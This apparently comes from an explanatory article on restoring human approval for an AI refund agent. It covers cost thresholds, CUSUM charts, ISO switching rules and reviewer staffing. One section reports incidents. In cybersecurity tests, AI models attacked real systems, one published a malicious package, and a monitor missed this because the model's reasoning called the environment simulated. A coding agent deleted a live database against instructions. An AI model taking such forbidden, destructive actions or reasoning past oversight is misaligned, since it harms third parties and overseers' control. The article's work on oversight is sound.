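Whether three is the right limit depends on costs. Suppose a harmful action costs $1,000, reviewing an action in advance costs $2, and reviewers catch half of the harmful actions. Approval pays for itself only if more than 0.4% of actions are harmful, so the company can tolerate being slow to detect a rise to 0.3%. A false alarm that restores approval for a month costs $20,000 in reviews and prevents $5,000 of harm, for a net loss of $15,000. If 1% of actions are harmful, the same month of approval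 saves a net $30,000.

Lowering the limit to two harmful actions would detect the rise to 1% in 96% of months, but it would also increase false alarms from 1.4% to 9% of months. The extra false alarms would cost about $1,100 per month on average. Faster detection would save only about $3,000 each time the agent got worse, so the lower limit would be worthwhile only for an agent that got worse every few months.

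### Keeping a running score

A monthly total is slow partly because nobody acts on it until the month ends. Hospitals have the same problem when they monitor surgeons. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, point out that adding up results over time before judging them can delay noticing that performance has changed. They recommend a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which updates a running score after every case.

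The company first chooses an acceptable harm rate, θ₀, and a worse rate that it wants to detect, θ₁. According to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, each result then changes the score as follows:

**after a harmful action, add ln(θ₁ ÷ θ₀)**

**after a clean action, add ln((1 − θ₁) ÷ (1 − θ₀)), which is negative**

The score never goes below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a limit. If the score is set to detect a rise in the rate of harmful actions from 0.1% to 1%, each harmful action adds 2.30 and each clean one subtracts about 0.009, so about 254 clean actions cancel one harmful one. Several harmful actions close together raise the score quickly. For example, if 100 clean audited actions follow each of the first two harmful ones, a score that starts at 0 is 2.3 after the first harmful action, 3.7 after the second and 5.1 after the third.

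Suppose the company sets the limit at 5 and updates the score as the auditor works through the same 5% sample. If the harm rate rises to 1%, the alarm sounds after an average of about 350 audited actions, or three weeks. By then the agent has taken about 70 harmful actions, compared with an average of about 114 under the monthly rule. False alarms are also rarer, about one in 100 months instead of one in 70.

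The improvement is useful but modest, because the score changes only when someone checks an action. If the auditor checked every action and the company raised the limit to 8 to keep false alarms rare, the alarm would come after two days and roughly 600 actions, only about six of them harmful. Checking everything would also take about as much work as approving everything, so it makes most sense for a short period after a change to the agent.

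The score would take nearly six months on average to detect a rise to only 0.3%, slightly longer than the monthly rule. A company that cares about a rise of that size should set θ₁ to 0.3% and accept a different balance between speed and false alarms. It can also run a separate score to detect improvement, which would help it decide when to relax supervision again.

A change in the mix of tasks can also set off the alarm. According to *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine*, a standard cumulative-sum chart may signal because the patients have changed, even though the surgery hasn't. Hospitals therefore adjust for each patient's preoperative risk. A shop could adjust its agent's score by expecting more errors on foreign-currency refunds than on routine ones. The adjusted score would show whether the agent had become worse at the same work. But the shop should also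 keep the unadjusted harm rate, because customers lose just as much money when the errors come from harder cases.

A company should test its chart on old data before relying on it. In *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons*, one type of chart never signalled a problem with a surgeon's operating times, while another type signalled four times, starting at the 52nd operation.

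### Switching rules from factory inspection

Setting the rule in advance also prevents a manager from explaining away bad results. Factories set such rules using an international standard for inspecting batches of goods. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) says the rules are meant to protect customers automatically if quality deteriorates and reward consistently good quality with cheaper inspection. The earlier edition, ISO (1999), lists records and administrative procedures among the things the method can cover, so applying it to an agent's refunds would be only a small extension.

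SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the thresholds. The last column lists suggested equivalents for a refund agent, with each day's refunds counted as a batch.

| Switch | Rule | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail within five or fewer in a row | Approval checkpoint returns |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass | Agent acts alone again, with retrospective review |
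| Normal to reduced | A score based on recent results reaches 30 | Sampled audit replaces full retrospective review |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails | Full retrospective review returns |
| Tightened to stopped | Five batches fail during tightened inspection | Agent stops issuing refunds |

Requiring two failures keeps one unlucky batch from triggering tighter inspection. If good batches fail the check 1% of the time by chance, then after one failure there is a 4% chance that another of the next four batches will fail. If the process has deteriorated and 30% of batches fail, the chance is 76%. For a supplier on reduced inspection, one failure is enough to bring back the normal sample, which makes sense because smaller samples are worse at telling good quality from bad.

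Companies are most likely to leave out the rule for stopping the agent. ISO notes that if a supplier on tightened inspection doesn't improve its process, sampling will very probably have to stop until it does. Without a stopping rule, a company could leave a bad agent running behind an approval checkpoint indefinitely, and reviewers would have to catch far more mistakes than planned.

The 2026 edition adds a procedure for skipping inspection of randomly chosen batches, with guidance on which suppliers and products qualify. It also applies the rules separately to each production process, so a new model should arguably have a separate count.

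Five days of audits that find no harmful refunds are weak evidence for removing an approval checkpoint again. If 1% of refunds are harmful and an auditor checks 20 a day, the auditor has a 37% chance of finding none in five days. The company should use the ISO rules to bring the checkpoint back quickly, but require a longer test before removing it again. When losses are permanent, one harmful action should be enough to restore approval, because waiting for a second could be ruinous.

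### What organisations restored after failures

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that a control it had relied on was missing. It had been testing how well its models could attack fictional computer systems in environments built by an outside company. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which the models broke into real systems.

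In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

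Anthropic found the incidents only because OpenAI disclosed a similar one on 21 July. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had known that the test environments were connected to the internet, and the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the attacks. Anthropic began a review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, as soon as it found signs that models might have reached the internet. It confirmed the first three break-ins the next day. Stopping before it had proof of harm was the right decision, because the tests were safe only if the environments were closed. Anthropic's first search missed the earliest incident, which dated from January, so a company that restores a checkpoint after an incident should assume that its first search for damage is incomplete.

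Anthropic responded by adding an automated reviewer rather than having people approve every action, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The reviewer blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked its partners to check before each evaluation that the environment is closed, to state what the model may attack, and to confirm that the task is possible. Confirming that the task is possible matters well beyond security tests, because agents often look for another route when they can't complete a task. A company might therefore restore approval whenever a system that its agent depends on is down.

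Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents after the tests had resumed. In July, it saw them as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, which had apparently believed that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved this way about 30% of the time, so an upgrade alone would not have been a good reason to relax the controls. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack.

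One of Anthropic's new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. An alarm that brings back a checkpoint should therefore rely on what the agent did, such as which addresses it contacted, and not only on the agent's explanation.

Cruise's driverless taxis are a clearer case of bringing back human control. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. About three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Cruise could still test its cars there with a safety driver, so the suspension in effect put a human back in the car. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. A rule for restoring a checkpoint is much weaker if the company it would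 restrict controls the evidence.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, despite instructions not to touch anything. Replit responded mostly with protections other than approval checkpoints. It separated development databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent could only plan. Separation is the better remedy for this failure because the agent had already ignored instructions.

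Amazon reportedly introduced sign-off rules for AI-assisted code changes in 2026, which are closer to an ordinary approval checkpoint. Such a rule can stop a bad change before it reaches customers. But like any review of finished code, it can't stop the agent from running a destructive command while it works on the change.

### Whether people can still do the work

Changing one setting can restore a checkpoint, but rebuilding effective review may take months. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Hsu and colleagues cite, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to take over when something goes wrong, while depriving them of the practice they need to do it well. Former reviewers will therefore be less prepared to handle an agent's failures the longer it has worked well without them.

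Staffing is an even more immediate problem. If reviewing an action properly takes three minutes, reviewing 10,000 a month takes 500 hours, or a little over three full-time jobs. Auditing 5% of them takes 25 hours. If a company kept only enough staff for the audit and then restored approval for everything, reviewers would have nine seconds for each action and would go back to rubber-stamping while the agent was making more mistakes than usual.

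Anthropic had a similar problem with the environments in which it trains its models. By spring 2026, automated checks were flagging faulty environments faster than people could deal with them. In April, the company froze changes to the environments for about a month and required every repaired one to pass a new review before it was used again. Even so, human reviewers dismissed some real faults as false alarms. Separately, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Few companies could move that many people, so most need a plan that requires less review.

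The easiest way to reduce the load is to restore approval only for the kind of action that is causing problems. If 500 of the 10,000 actions are large refunds and most of the new mistakes involve those, the audit staff could review every large refund in advance in the same 25 hours. The company can also slow the agent down until the queue is manageable. Either option is better than asking a few people to approve everything.

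Reviewers also need to keep practising. The company could continue to require approval for a random 2% of actions, which would take about ten hours a month and keep the approval software working. With a harm rate of 0.1%, those 200 requests a month would include a harmful one only about once every five months, so the company should add planted mistakes. It should also rotate the work among several people, because a single experienced reviewer might have resigned or be on holiday when the alarm sounds.

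AWS advises companies to test every quarter that they can return an agent to an earlier version, since many don't discover that the procedure is broken until they need it. A company can also test a removed checkpoint by switching it back on for a day without warning the reviewers. It would learn how long requests wait, how many planted mistakes the reviewers catch, and whether anyone still has permission to approve requests.

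If the test goes badly, the company should plan to stop the agent after an alarm instead of relying on human approval. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent with a well-tested way to fail safely may be less risky than one that hands over to an unreliable person. For a refund agent, failing safely could mean leaving requests in a queue and telling customers to expect a delay. The shop would then need someone who still knows how to issue a refund by hand.
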